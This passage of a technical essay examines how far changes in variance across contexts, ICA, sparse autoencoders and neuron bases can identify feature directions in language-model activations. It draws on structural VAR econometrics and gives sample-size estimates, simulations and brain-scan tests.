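Σ_2 − Σ_1 = [3.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64] and Σ_3 − Σ_1 = [2.44, 1.92; 1.92, 2.56]

Solving (Σ_3 − Σ_1)a = μ(Σ_2 − Σ_1)a gives a = (1, −0.75) with μ = 1/3 and a = (0, 1.25) with μ = 4. Multiplying each a by Σ_2 − Σ_1 gives vectors along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the correct writing directions for cat and happy. The ordinary method, applied to contexts 1 and 2, misses them by 6 and 25 degrees because it doesn't remove the formal feature's variance.

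This requires three contexts instead of two, and a fourth to test the result. The other features must also stay almost exactly constant. If thousands of them change slightly, their contributions no longer cancel, and the differences again contain more features than dimensions.

### Directions without coefficients

Identifying a feature's writing direction no longer lets us measure the feature. In the example, applying (1, −0.75) to an activation gives the cat coefficient minus 0.75 times the formal coefficient. No reading direction gives the cat coefficient alone, because such a direction would have to be perpendicular to both the happy and formal directions, and in two dimensions only the zero vector is.

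If few features are active at once, a nonlinear calculation can recover the coefficients. Basis pursuit, for instance, finds the coefficients that reproduce the activation with the smallest total absolute value. In the example, it gives the right answer whenever a single feature is active. But if cat and formal are both active with coefficient 1, the activation is (1, 1), and basis pursuit returns 0.25 for cat and 1.25 for happy, because those coefficients total 1.5 instead of 2.

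Garg and colleagues compare how many dimensions linear and nonlinear reading require. If at most k of m features are active at once, basis pursuit, a nonlinear method, can recover every coefficient exactly from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), by a classical theorem. Garg and colleagues prove that approximate linear reading needs a number of dimensions that grows roughly with the square of k. Giving each linear probe a bias and a nonlinear output hardly changes this requirement. A model could therefore store features that no linear probe reads well, even if someone knew all of their writing directions.

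### Using the shape of the distribution

Independent component analysis (ICA) can also solve the rotation problem, without using regimes. It assumes that the hidden coefficients are mutually independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian.

The market with both slopes equal to one shows why this helps. Suppose each shock is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Then p = (s₁ − s₂)/2 and q = (s₁ + s₂)/2 are uncorrelated, but exactly one of price and quantity moves each day, so they are not independent and can't be the two shocks. The combinations p + q and q − p are independent, and they are the true shocks s₁ and s₂. If the shocks were Gaussian, price and quantity would be independent as well as uncorrelated, and we couldn't tell from the data whether the shocks were p and q or p + q and q − p.

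ICA whitens the data, then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from Gaussian as possible. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than its parts. One measure of distance from Gaussian is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian variable and high for one that is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. An equal mixture of two independent variables with the same excess kurtosis has half that excess kurtosis.

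Sparse features should be easy for ICA to find. A feature that is on with strength 1 in a fraction p of tokens has an excess kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. This is 95 for a feature that fires on 1 per cent of tokens and 995 for one that fires on 0.1 per cent. It is about zero for a feature that fires on 21 per cent of tokens, so a search based on kurtosis alone would have trouble finding that feature.

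Economic shocks are much closer to Gaussian. Montiel Olea and colleagues review the SVAR papers that began using ICA in 2017, and they object mainly to the assumption of independence. Identification through heteroskedasticity fails in their model of shared volatility, and so does ICA. Two shocks that grow and shrink together are dependent even if they are uncorrelated. If they are also Gaussian apart from the shared volatility, their joint distribution looks the same after any rotation, so the ICA estimate is essentially arbitrary. Independence can at least be tested by checking whether the estimated shocks are independent. Montiel Olea and colleagues did this for a standard model of US monetary policy and rejected independence in some versions but not in others.

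### ICA on language models

*ICA Lens* (June 2026) applies ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million activations from each layer. On raw activations, ordinary ICA software converged fully in only two of GPT-2's 12 layers. Dividing each activation by its length raised this to eight, and accepting a layer when 95 per cent of its components had converged raised it to ten. For layers that still failed, the researchers halved the number of components and tried again.

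They then drew 50 components at random from each model and tried to describe what each one responds to. They labelled 127 of the 150 with high confidence and found only eight unclear. A second person tested the 127 labels by writing prompts that should activate the component and prompts that should not. The tests supported 121 of the labels fully and the other six partly. For example, a component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon in a team game, and 0.2 on a sentence with the same grammar about leaving before dinner. The audit covered only ICA components, so it doesn't show whether people would find SAE features easier or harder to label.

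The comparison with SAEs used two standard tests. The first, sparse probing, measures how well a classifier can detect a topic from a few components. ICA was competitive with large public SAEs and better than PCA in all three models. The second test removes the components most associated with a topic and checks whether this hurts classifiers for that topic more than classifiers for other topics. ICA did better than the SAEs when the researchers removed few components, but the SAEs did as well, and sometimes better, when they removed many. *ICA Lens* notes that this second test is sensitive to its settings.

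ICA and SAEs agree only partly on the directions. In each model, the audited components in the middle of the range of similarity to SAE directions had cosines of 0.42 to 0.44 with their nearest SAE direction, an angle of about 65 degrees. The closest components had cosines of 0.68 to 0.75. People can label directions from both methods, so we can't use ease of labeling to tell which set, if either, contains the model's own features.

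ICA also finds at most d components, because it begins by whitening. In superposition, it would have to leave out or merge some features. Some versions of ICA can find more components than dimensions, but *ICA Lens* leaves them for future work.

### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

SAEs allow more features than dimensions and use sparsity to choose among the possible solutions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) study when two training runs must reach the same solution in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Here the columns of B are the SAE's decoder directions, and only a few of the coefficients s can be nonzero.

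They begin with an impossibility theorem. For some dictionaries, the directions don't determine the coefficients, because different coefficients can reconstruct every activation equally well. The proof uses two pairs of directions in one plane. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), ignoring their lengths, and two features can be active at once. The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first pair and also two thirds of the sum of the second pair. Both reconstructions are exact and equally sparse, so two SAEs with identical dictionaries can assign different features to the same token.

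A condition called restricted isometry rules this out. It requires that

(1 − δ)|s|² ≤ |Bs|² ≤ (1 + δ)|s|²

for every sufficiently sparse s, where |s|² is the sum of the squared coefficients and δ is small. In other words, any small set of directions must be nearly perpendicular. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) are only 27 degrees apart, so the dictionary in the example fails.

Nobody can check every small set in a dictionary of thousands of directions, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for features that are active in the same token or in a pair of tokens drawn from the data. They prove that two SAEs that satisfy this version and reconstruct the activations almost perfectly must have nearly the same directions and coefficients, apart from order and sign. They also assume that features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, so that no two always appear together, and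 that the features' coefficients vary enough within each combination. While checking the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, they found that their original version of the assumption about coefficients was too weak, and they fixed it.

Both this theorem and Kruskal's require features to vary in different ways. Kruskal's relies on differences in variance between contexts, while this one relies on differences in which features are active on each token. This theorem guarantees only that two runs agree.

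### How stable are SAEs in practice?

Nelson and colleagues trained several SAEs on activations from Pythia-160M, using a different random seed for each. Each SAE had 4,096 directions for 768 dimensions, with 40 active features per token. They matched the directions between runs and measured the average cosine between matched directions. They also measured overlap, the share of features active in either run that were active in both.

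| Version of SAE | Reconstruction error | Cosine between matched directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also trained towards restricted isometry | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also with a more powerful encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The directions are more stable than the coefficients, as the impossibility theorem suggests they could be. In the standard version, paired directions from the two runs are fairly close on average, but fewer than half of the active features are the same in both runs. Allowing negative coefficients helped most. Without them, an SAE may need separate entries for a direction and its opposite.

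Nelson and colleagues' two versions, in the last two rows, were less stable on this model than the simpler one in the second row, though training towards restricted isometry gave the highest overlap, 0.59, on an image model. On artificial data with randomly chosen directions, the version with the powerful encoder was almost perfectly stable, with cosine and overlap both above 0.99. It also reconstructed that data almost perfectly, whereas its error on Pythia was about 15 per cent of the activations' squared length. The theorem requires an error close to zero, so it gives little assurance about SAEs trained on real activations.

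More training data helps, though slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with one trained on 500 million. It counted a feature as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the larger run, with cosines above 0.7. The table gives the share recovered on Gemma-2-2B for BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active features, and ReLU SAEs, the classic version.

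| Activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference with 5 million activations and closer with 25 million. An SAE can therefore seem fully trained by reconstruction quality, the usual measure, even though most of its directions would still change with more data.

Even these figures may overstate how much the data determine. Ghosh and colleagues show three matched pairs of features as examples, and in two of them the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. With thousands of possible positions, this is very unlikely to be chance, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. Runs with different starting weights might agree less. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data brings two SAEs into agreement if, among other conditions,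 the training objective has a unique best dictionary. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data won't determine which one an SAE learns.

Some evidence suggests that SAEs have this problem. Ghosh and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and others, which found that the features that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in low-dimensional spaces. These spaces stay the same from run to run, but the directions inside them differ. The lemma predicts this pattern for features that share a variance path.

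### Do neurons already supply the directions?

A different answer is that the network's neurons already provide the directions, so nobody has to search for them. Each layer of a language model contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each neuron applies its own nonlinear function before adding its fixed vector to the residual stream, so the neurons have definite axes even though the stream does not.

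Researchers largely abandoned neurons because many respond to several unrelated things. Several papers from 2026 argue that they gave up too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide, and used them to trace which parts of a model cause its outputs. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the broadest case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to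 interpret.

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have a single effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers, which suggests that writing directions may be stable.

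In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without any training. Steering with these neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

There is less agreement about how few neurons matter at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, call neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the paper's sparsity figures come from one model, in which keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons raised the prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on added loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell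 from 38 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed was about 20 times as high because the largest model has many more neurons. A complete explanation of one token in terms of neurons may therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to understand.

The neurons' output vectors aren't a mathematical basis for the residual stream because there are more of them than dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so about 459,000 output vectors share 4,096 dimensions. The residual stream activation alone therefore doesn't determine how strongly each neuron fired. Unlike an economist, however, a researcher can record the neurons' activations as the model runs. Both B and s are then known for the part of the residual stream that comes from neurons, so neither needs to be identified.

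The rest of the stream comes from the token embeddings and from attention. An attention head copies information through a small set of internal coordinates, but it applies no nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, so one can rotate these coordinates without changing the head's output. Neurons may also be too small a unit for some purposes. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. To find a single direction for that fact, one would still have to decide how to combine these neurons.

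### What changes in variance would add

The variance method assumes less about the features than ICA does. The coefficients may be Gaussian and need only be uncorrelated within each context, but the researcher has to supply the contexts. Contexts can also remove dependence that would cause errors in ICA. In the earlier example, the wings and feathers features are correlated in a mixed context but independent within passages about birds, as ICA requires.

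These two features have the same variance path, so changes in variance identify only the plane that contains them. ICA applied to the bird passages could find the directions inside that plane. The two methods therefore work well in sequence. Changes in variance divide the features into groups, and ICA then uses the shape of the distribution to separate the features within each group. For example, if 4,096 features fell into 64 groups of 64, and each group had its own variance path, the variances would fix all but about 129,000 of the 8.4 million undetermined angles, leaving ICA to find the remaining 1.5 per cent.

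Variances could help SAEs choose between directions that are equally sparse. Suppose two perpendicular features are always active together. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees still leaves two active coefficients, so limiting the number of active features doesn't distinguish the rotated pair from the true one. If the features' variances are (1, 1) in one context and (4, 2) in another, the rotated coefficients are uncorrelated in the first context but have a correlation of 0.33 in the second. One could apply the same check to the spaces in which SAE directions change between seeds, and choose the directions whose coefficients are uncorrelated in every context. This would work only if the features in those spaces have different variance paths and are not correlated for other reasons.

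Researchers don't need the method to identify neurons, but they could use neurons to test its assumptions. They can record a neuron's activation on every token, so they can directly measure its variance in code, legal text and French, and its correlations with other neurons. If most neurons' variances changed by similar factors between contexts, or if neurons were strongly correlated within every context, the method would probably have trouble with the parts of the residual stream that neurons don't explain. Recording the neurons would take much less work than first estimating thousands of unknown directions.

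## How many contexts and tokens would it take?

Economists usually separate two to five shocks, whereas one layer of a language model may have thousands of features. Activations are far more plentiful than quarterly GDP figures, but the number of features makes the problem harder. An estimated direction can pick up a little of every other feature, so the errors add up over more features. Many features will also have nearly the same variance path as another, which makes them hard to tell apart. Bi and colleagues calculate how many observations are needed when the features are independent and Gaussian, there are as many features as dimensions, and B is the same in every context.

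### The cost of similar variance paths

Scale the features, as in the lemma, so that each has an average variance of one. For features i and j, let

S_ij = average over contexts of (λ_ik − λ_jk)² / (λ_ik λ_jk)

This is the Fisher information per token about the rotation that mixes the two features, and it measures how sharply the data distinguish the correct angle from a slightly wrong one. If the paths are the same, S_ij is zero. If they are nearly the same, a rotation changes the covariance matrices only slightly, and it takes many tokens to tell that change from sampling noise. Halving the gap between two paths cuts S_ij to about a quarter, so the same accuracy takes about four times as many tokens.

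The total cost of separating feature j from all the others is the sum of the inverses:

E_j = Σ 1/S_ij, over all features i other than j

Bi and colleagues call this an energy because physicists use the same kind of sum for particles that repel each other. The error in feature j is the share of its estimated coefficient's variance that comes from other features. With n tokens in total, divided equally between the contexts, this error is roughly E_j/n. An error of 0.02 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees after whitening.

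Two theorems support this formula. No method that returns directions that are perpendicular after whitening can guarantee an error below a constant times E_j/(n + E_j), even if the variance paths are known. The method that searches for one feature at a time has an error of at most a constant times E_j/n once n is large enough.

For the cat and happy features, with growth factors of 4 and 2 between two contexts, S_ij is 0.15 and its inverse is 6.7. Getting the error down to 0.02 would take about 330 tokens. If the growth factors were 4 and 3, that would take about 1,800 tokens.

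Features with very different paths also raise the number of tokens needed when there are many of them. Suppose one feature's variance grows by a factor of 4 while 4,095 others keep the same variance. Each of the others adds only 1.8 to the energy, but together they add about 7,300, so reaching an error of 0.02 would take about 360,000 tokens.

Sampling noise also makes unchanged features appear to have changed. With 100,000 Gaussian tokens in each of two contexts, standard results on random matrices imply that the unchanged features' estimated growth factors would range from about 0.56 to 1.79. A changed feature would stand out only if its true factor were above about 1.34 or below about 0.75. With a million tokens per context, these thresholds would be about 1.09 and 0.91.

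### Crowding on a line, in a plane and in space

Because each variance path averages one, a path over K contexts contains K − 1 free numbers. With two contexts, every feature is therefore a point on a line. With three contexts it is a point in a plane, and with four it is a point in three-dimensional space. If the variances stay within fixed limits, S_ij is roughly the squared distance between two points. The energy then depends on how closely d points have to crowd together:

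- On a line, evenly spread neighbours are about 1/d apart. The nearest feature costs about d², the next d²/4, the next d²/9, and so on. This sum converges, so the energy is of order d².
- In a plane, neighbours are about 1/√d apart. At m times that distance there is a ring of about m features, each costing d/m², so the ring costs d/m. Adding up the rings gives d log d.
- In three dimensions, neighbours are about 1/d^(1/3) apart. The shell at m times that distance holds about m² features, each costing d^(2/3)/m². Every shell therefore costs the same, d^(2/3), and there are about d^(1/3) shells, so the total is of order d.

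More contexts can't reduce the number of tokens needed below order d, because each of the other d − 1 features adds at least a fixed amount, however different its variance path is.

The table gives the orders that Bi and colleagues prove. The necessary sizes apply to any arrangement of variance paths. The sufficient sizes are for well-spread paths, meaning the points fill the available region without large gaps or close pairs.

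| Contexts | Necessary order | For d = 4,096 | Sufficient order | For d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | d² | 17 million | d³ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | d log d | 34,000 | d² | 17 million |
| 4 | d | 4,096 | d^(5/3) | 1 million |

These figures leave out constant factors, which the theorems don't specify and which could be large. The figures therefore show how the requirement grows, but not how many tokens to collect. For example, 4,096 tokens divided among four contexts would be too few to give an invertible covariance matrix in any of them.

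Real variance paths are unlikely to be well spread. If the paths are random, some pairs will be very close. With two contexts, the average energy then rises from order d² to order d³. With four, the average is still of order d, but the worst feature's energy is of order d^(4/3), or about 66,000 for 4,096 features. With five or more, even the worst feature's energy is of order d, so five contexts are a safer minimum than four.

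### What the simulations add

The necessary and sufficient sizes are far apart, and the simulation results are much closer to the necessary ones. Bi and colleagues ran joint diagonalisation on four contexts with well-spread paths. As they increased the number of dimensions from 27 to 1,000, the number of observations per dimension needed for an average error of 0.1 grew by a factor of 1.4. The energy formula predicted a factor of 1.5, while the proved sufficient size would have grown by a factor of 11. They conjecture that with four or more contexts a sample proportional to d is enough, apart from logarithmic factors, but they haven't proved it.

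With eight contexts and random variances between 0.5 and 1.5, 400 observations per dimension gave an error of about 0.02 at every size from 16 to 256 dimensions. If this held at 4,096 dimensions, the same accuracy would take about 1.6 million tokens, or 205,000 per context. Ghosh and colleagues trained their largest SAEs on 500 million activations, so collecting 1.6 million would be easy.

The computation also looks manageable. A run with 1,000 dimensions took 6 to 21 minutes on one processor core. The time for each pass through all the pairs of coordinates grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, so 4,096 dimensions would take roughly 7 to 24 hours if the number of passes stayed the same. Finding contexts in which the variance paths are as varied as in the simulation is probably harder.

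### Choosing contexts that differ in several ways

Adding contexts doesn't help much if they all vary along one line. Suppose we build eleven contexts by mixing prose and code, with the share of code rising from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. If we subtract the means of prose and code separately, each feature's variance in a mixture is a weighted average of its variances in pure prose and pure code. After scaling, each path is one plus some multiple of the same list of eleven numbers, so all the paths lie on a line. The features are as crowded as they would be with two contexts, and the number of tokens needed still grows as d².

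Bi and colleagues showed this effect in a simulation that used eight contexts and 1,600 observations per dimension throughout. The error rose from 0.055 with 8 features to 0.68 with 256 when the paths lay on a line, but hardly changed when the paths spread out in three or seven dimensions.

The problem can easily arise in less obvious forms. Suppose the contexts are novels and news in English and French. If switching language multiplies a feature's variance by one factor and switching genre multiplies it by another, each path depends on only two numbers, so the paths lie on a surface and four contexts do no better in this respect than three. Adding code, legal text and conversation would probably help more than adding novels and news in Spanish.

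Combining many good contexts into one weighted sum of covariance matrices has the same drawback, because it projects all the points onto a line. Bi and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the average error of the sum's eigenvectors is at least of order d²/n, whatever the number of contexts or the weights. In the eight-context simulation, the error of one random combination rose from 0.47 with 16 features to 0.84 with 256, compared with about 0.02 for joint diagonalisation. The combination is still a good starting point for joint diagonalisation, which brought the error within 13 per cent of its final value in three passes.

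An efficient design would give each feature its own pattern of high and low variance across contexts. Bi and colleagues simulated 16 contexts in which each feature had a variance of 1.5 in eight contexts and 0.5 in the other eight, and any two features differed in at least four contexts. They prove that for designs like this, with a number of contexts proportional to log d, a sample of order d log d suffices. Nobody can assign patterns to the features of a trained model, but the result suggests choosing contexts that each change many features at once. By contrast, Lee and colleagues note that in their setting, where features drive one another, the number of contexts must grow at least in proportion to the number of features if each intervention targets only one feature.

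Dividing the data into more contexts stops helping once the contexts capture the main ways in which the variances change. In another simulation, 32 sources had variances that rose and fell in combinations of three slow waves. Bi and colleagues cut one recording of 25,600 observations into equal segments and treated each segment as a context:

| Segments | Observations per dimension in each | Error |
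|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.371 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.0067 |
| 32 | 25 | 0.0057 |
| 256 | 3 | 0.0097 |

Anything from 8 to 64 segments worked well. With 64, each segment had 12.5 observations per dimension. For an activation with 4,096 dimensions, the same ratio would be about 51,000 tokens per context.

### A test on brain scans

The simulations satisfy the model's assumptions by design, so a test on real data is more informative. Bi and colleagues used scans of 813 people, recorded during seven tasks and at rest, and treated these as eight contexts. They split the subjects into two groups at random and ran the method on each, looking for 200 components. They measured the discrepancy between matched components as one minus their squared correlation, so zero means perfect agreement.

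With 400 subjects in each half, the mean discrepancy was 0.72, but the energy formula, corrected for correlation over time, predicted 0.12. The formula was much better at predicting which components would be unstable. With 50 subjects in each half, the rank correlation between a component's energy and its discrepancy was 0.84. Energy can therefore help identify unstable directions even when the formula badly underestimates how unstable they are.

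Under the model, doubling the data should roughly halve the discrepancy once it is small, but the discrepancies levelled off as the number of subjects grew. A model with a permanent floor fitted the 128 components with enough usable data, and the median floor was 0.59. The components may not exist, or their directions may vary between tasks, but there are other possible explanations.

Bi and colleagues think the floor mostly reflects saturation. Components with nearly the same variance path are weakly identified, so the discrepancy stays close to its maximum until the sample is large enough to separate them. None of the fits to half the data had fully converged, which could also have added to the disagreement. The formula also assumes that everyone shares the same B. If people's brains differ, hundreds of scans of one person contain less information about the group than the formula assumes.

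The floor doesn't measure how wrong the directions are, because some errors affect both halves equally. In simulations where each context moved the writing directions by about a tenth of their length, the error levelled off at about 0.022 however much data there was. Giving all the features a correlation of 0.1 with each other left an error of about 0.006. Comparing two halves would reveal neither error, since both would give the same slightly wrong directions. With activations, a small gap between the halves therefore wouldn't show that the model is right. If more tokens don't close the gap, that would be a reason to check for near-identical variance paths and unfinished fits before rejecting the model.

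The brain scans also show that contexts with different names may not differ in useful ways. Eight segments of rest gave energies similar to those of seven tasks plus rest. At 50 subjects per half, the mean discrepancies were 0.89 for rest and 0.86 for tasks plus rest, though both are too close to the maximum for the comparison to be very informative. One way to compare sets of contexts for a language model, using little compute, would be to run joint diagonalisation on a pilot sample and calculate the energies from the estimated variance paths.

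### Neighbouring tokens are not independent

The estimate of 1.6 million tokens assumes that each token is independent of the others. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that after an SAE feature activates, later activations stay aligned with its direction. The effect lasted longer in real documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents, and its duration varied widely between features. In an SAE trained to learn how long each feature persists, most features faded quickly, but a small group persisted and carried information such as the current subject.

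Persistence increases the number of tokens needed mainly when both features have it. Suppose each feature's correlation with its own past shrinks by a constant factor per token, φ_i for one feature and φ_j for the other. Separating them takes about (1 + φ_iφ_j)/(1 − φ_iφ_j) times as many tokens as it would without persistence. This ratio is about 100 if both factors are 0.99, but about 3 if one is 0.99 and the other is 0.5. Features for topic and style would therefore be hard to separate from each other, but not from features for individual words.

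The multiplier can be too low in small samples. Bi and colleagues simulated features that all had a factor of 0.8, for which the formula gives a multiplier of 4.6. With 800 observations per dimension, the error was about five times as large as for independent observations, but with 200 it was about eleven times as large. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by taking a few widely spaced tokens from each of many documents.

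### Heavy tails and silent features

Sparse features have heavy-tailed distributions, but the heavy tails matter less if the features are independent. The error in a direction depends on the estimated covariances between features, and for independent features the variance of those estimates depends only on the features' variances, not on the shape of their distributions. In simulations by Bi and colleagues, features with moderately heavy tails gave the same errors as Gaussian ones when there were at least 200 observations per dimension.

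Identifying directions takes more data when features tend to be large on the same tokens. *Sample Complexity of Causal Identification with Temporal Heterogeneity* (Rathod, Belsare et al., 2026) studies shocks that follow a multivariate Student's t-distribution, in which one random scale multiplies all of them. It proves that methods based on sample covariances need more data by a factor of 1 + 3/(ν − 4), where a smaller ν means heavier tails. This factor is 1.5 for ν = 10 and 4 for ν = 5, and it grows without limit as ν approaches 4.

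Tokens with unusually large activations could have this effect in a language model. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that very rare outliers inflated the variance in some directions, and excluded activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the average. The same exclusion would be sensible here, but it selects tokens by their features, so removing more than a few could create slight correlations.

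The variance of very rare features is harder to estimate. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about 20 times in a context of 205,000 tokens, so the standard error of its estimated variance would be at least 22 per cent. The simulations don't include features this sparse.

Some features are almost inactive in some contexts. Bi and colleagues' theorems exclude this case by requiring every variance to stay within fixed limits, and their constants get worse as those limits widen. But a feature that nearly disappears in one context is easy to separate from one that doesn't. In the simulations, widening the range of variances from 0.5–1.5 to 0.1–1.9 reduced the error from 0.043 to 0.012 at 200 observations per dimension.

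The difficulty arises when two features are both barely active in the same context. S_ij depends on the ratio of their variances, so variances of 0.001 and 0.002 count as much as variances of 1 and 2. In real activations, rounding errors or slight correlations with stronger features could easily hide differences that small. The energy formula would then overstate what that context contributes.

### Nearly singular covariance matrices

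Whitening divides activations by their standard deviation in each principal direction, and in some directions they hardly vary. Wang, Ge and colleagues measured this with 10 million activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. They calculated the effective rank, which is the number of equally strong directions that would give the same spread of standard deviations. It was about 90 per cent of the full dimension for the residual stream but only about 60 per cent for attention outputs, where a quarter of the directions had a standard deviation below 1 per cent of the largest.

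Bi and colleagues prove that if x = Bs holds exactly, the error of their method has the same distribution for every invertible B, however close to singular. But computers often store activations with a relative precision of only about 1 per cent, and whitening magnifies the rounding errors in the weakest directions. A related problem arises in layers where certain coordinates take large, nearly constant values on every token. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lu et al., 2026) reports such layers, mostly in vision and biology models. Subtracting the mean removes the constant part, but the small differences that remain may have lost much of their precision.

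The residual stream is therefore a better place to start than the attention outputs. An analysis of the attention outputs could keep only the few thousand strongest principal directions, but it would miss any feature that lies mainly in the others.

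## How can one tell whether an identified direction means anything?

Even with enough tokens and well-chosen contexts, the method returns only a numbered list of directions, without labels. Economists have the same difficulty and call it the labelling problem. Changes in variance can identify a column of B, but economists need information other than the covariances to tell whether that column corresponds to oil supply or monetary policy.

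### How economists name a shock

*Blended Identification in Structural VARs* (Carriero, Marcellino and Tornese, 2022) combines changes in variance with the information that economists already use to tell shocks apart. Sign restrictions specify which way each variable should move after a shock. Narrative restrictions use the historical record. For example, the Federal Reserve tightened policy sharply in October 1979, so the monetary policy shock for that month should be contractionary and the main cause of the surprise change in the interest rate. Economists can also label a shock by its correlation with an outside instrument, such as crop yields for a supply shock.

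Used alone, signs and narratives usually leave a range of possible models. Changes in variance can narrow that range, sometimes to a single model, while the signs or narratives supply the names. One of the paper's applications is an oil market model by Lutz Kilian and Daniel Murphy, which defines its shocks by these signs:

| Variable | Supply disruption | Aggregate demand | Oil-specific demand |
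|---|---|---|---|
| Oil production | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| World economic activity | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Real oil price | Rises | Rises | Rises |

The three patterns remain different if we reverse all the signs in a column, so we can use them to name a shock whose sign is unknown. A fourth pattern, in which production falls while activity and the price rise, matches none of the model's named shocks. If each of three estimated shocks were equally likely to show any of the four patterns, the three shocks would match the three names by chance about 9 per cent of the time. A match is therefore only weak evidence for the names.

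Carriero and colleagues fitted the model to monthly data from 1971 to 2015, with three variance regimes. In the original model, which uses the signs and a limit on how strongly oil supply responds to the price, oil-specific demand accounts for between 20 and 60 per cent of the forecast variance of world economic activity. With changes in variance added, oil market shocks account for a negligible share. An earlier study had added narrative restrictions to the same model instead and revised the estimated effects of the shocks in a very similar way. That agreement is good evidence for the revision, because the two studies added different information.

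The evidence that the variances separate these shocks is less settled. Carriero and colleagues find strong evidence against proportional changes in variance for every pair of shocks, whereas the studies of the October 1987 break could not reject proportional changes for two of them. Carriero and colleagues' longer sample and extra regime may explain the difference, but they also estimated the regime dates from the data, which can exaggerate differences in variance. Their procedure also discards any estimate that violates the sign restrictions, so the shocks always match their names. One would have to estimate B without those restrictions and compare the results to find out whether the variances support the names.

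Blending doesn't relax the assumptions about the shocks either. Carriero and colleagues agree with Montiel Olea and colleagues that the variance method needs stronger assumptions than standard methods. But Carriero and colleagues reply that some popular models with sign restrictions already assume constant variances and Gaussian shocks, which the data contradict.

### How far the names can be trusted

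Lewis (2025), in *Identification Based on Higher Moments in Macroeconometrics*, treats the interpretability of statistically identified shocks as a key issue for anyone adopting these methods, and lists blending as an area of ongoing research. In the 2018 paper on volatility without regimes, Lewis argues that naming shocks takes less information than identifying them. An economist who doubts that an entry of B is exactly zero may still believe that it is small, and can use that belief to choose between the estimated columns. If several plausible rules choose the same column, readers who disagree about the rules can still accept the result.

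Lewis also accepts that no column may fit the theory. One response is to test the usual restrictions on the identified shocks, as economists did with Kilian's ordering. Economists normally have to assume that an instrument is unrelated to the other shocks, but they can also test this once changes in variance have separated the shocks, as Schlaak, Rieth and Podstawski (2023) do in *Monetary policy, external instruments, and heteroskedasticity*.

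A set of labelled tokens could serve the same purpose for a language model. If a direction represents numbers, its coefficient should be correlated with a label for number tokens, and the other coefficients should not be. But a researcher with 4,096 directions has many more chances to find a false match than an economist choosing among a handful of columns. Even if all 4,096 coefficients were unrelated to the label, the largest correlation across 200 labelled tokens would be about 0.27. On 200 new tokens, the same coefficient would typically have a correlation of about 0.07, so researchers should name a direction using one set of tokens and test that name on another.

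### Unique directions that are not concepts

A direction can be unique and reproducible but still depend on the text collection. In the earlier example, the method returned b₁ + 0.5b₂ for the legal feature, and the 0.5 came from the text. If 70 per cent of legal passages were formal instead of 90, the method would return b₁ + 0.3b₂, which is 10 degrees away, although the network is the same. Every sample from either collection would reproduce that collection's direction.

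A direction may also represent something that the model computes but never uses. The covariance matrices at a layer depend only on the text and the earlier layers. Replacing all the later layers with random ones would not change any Σ_k, so no analysis of these matrices can show what the later layers do with a direction.

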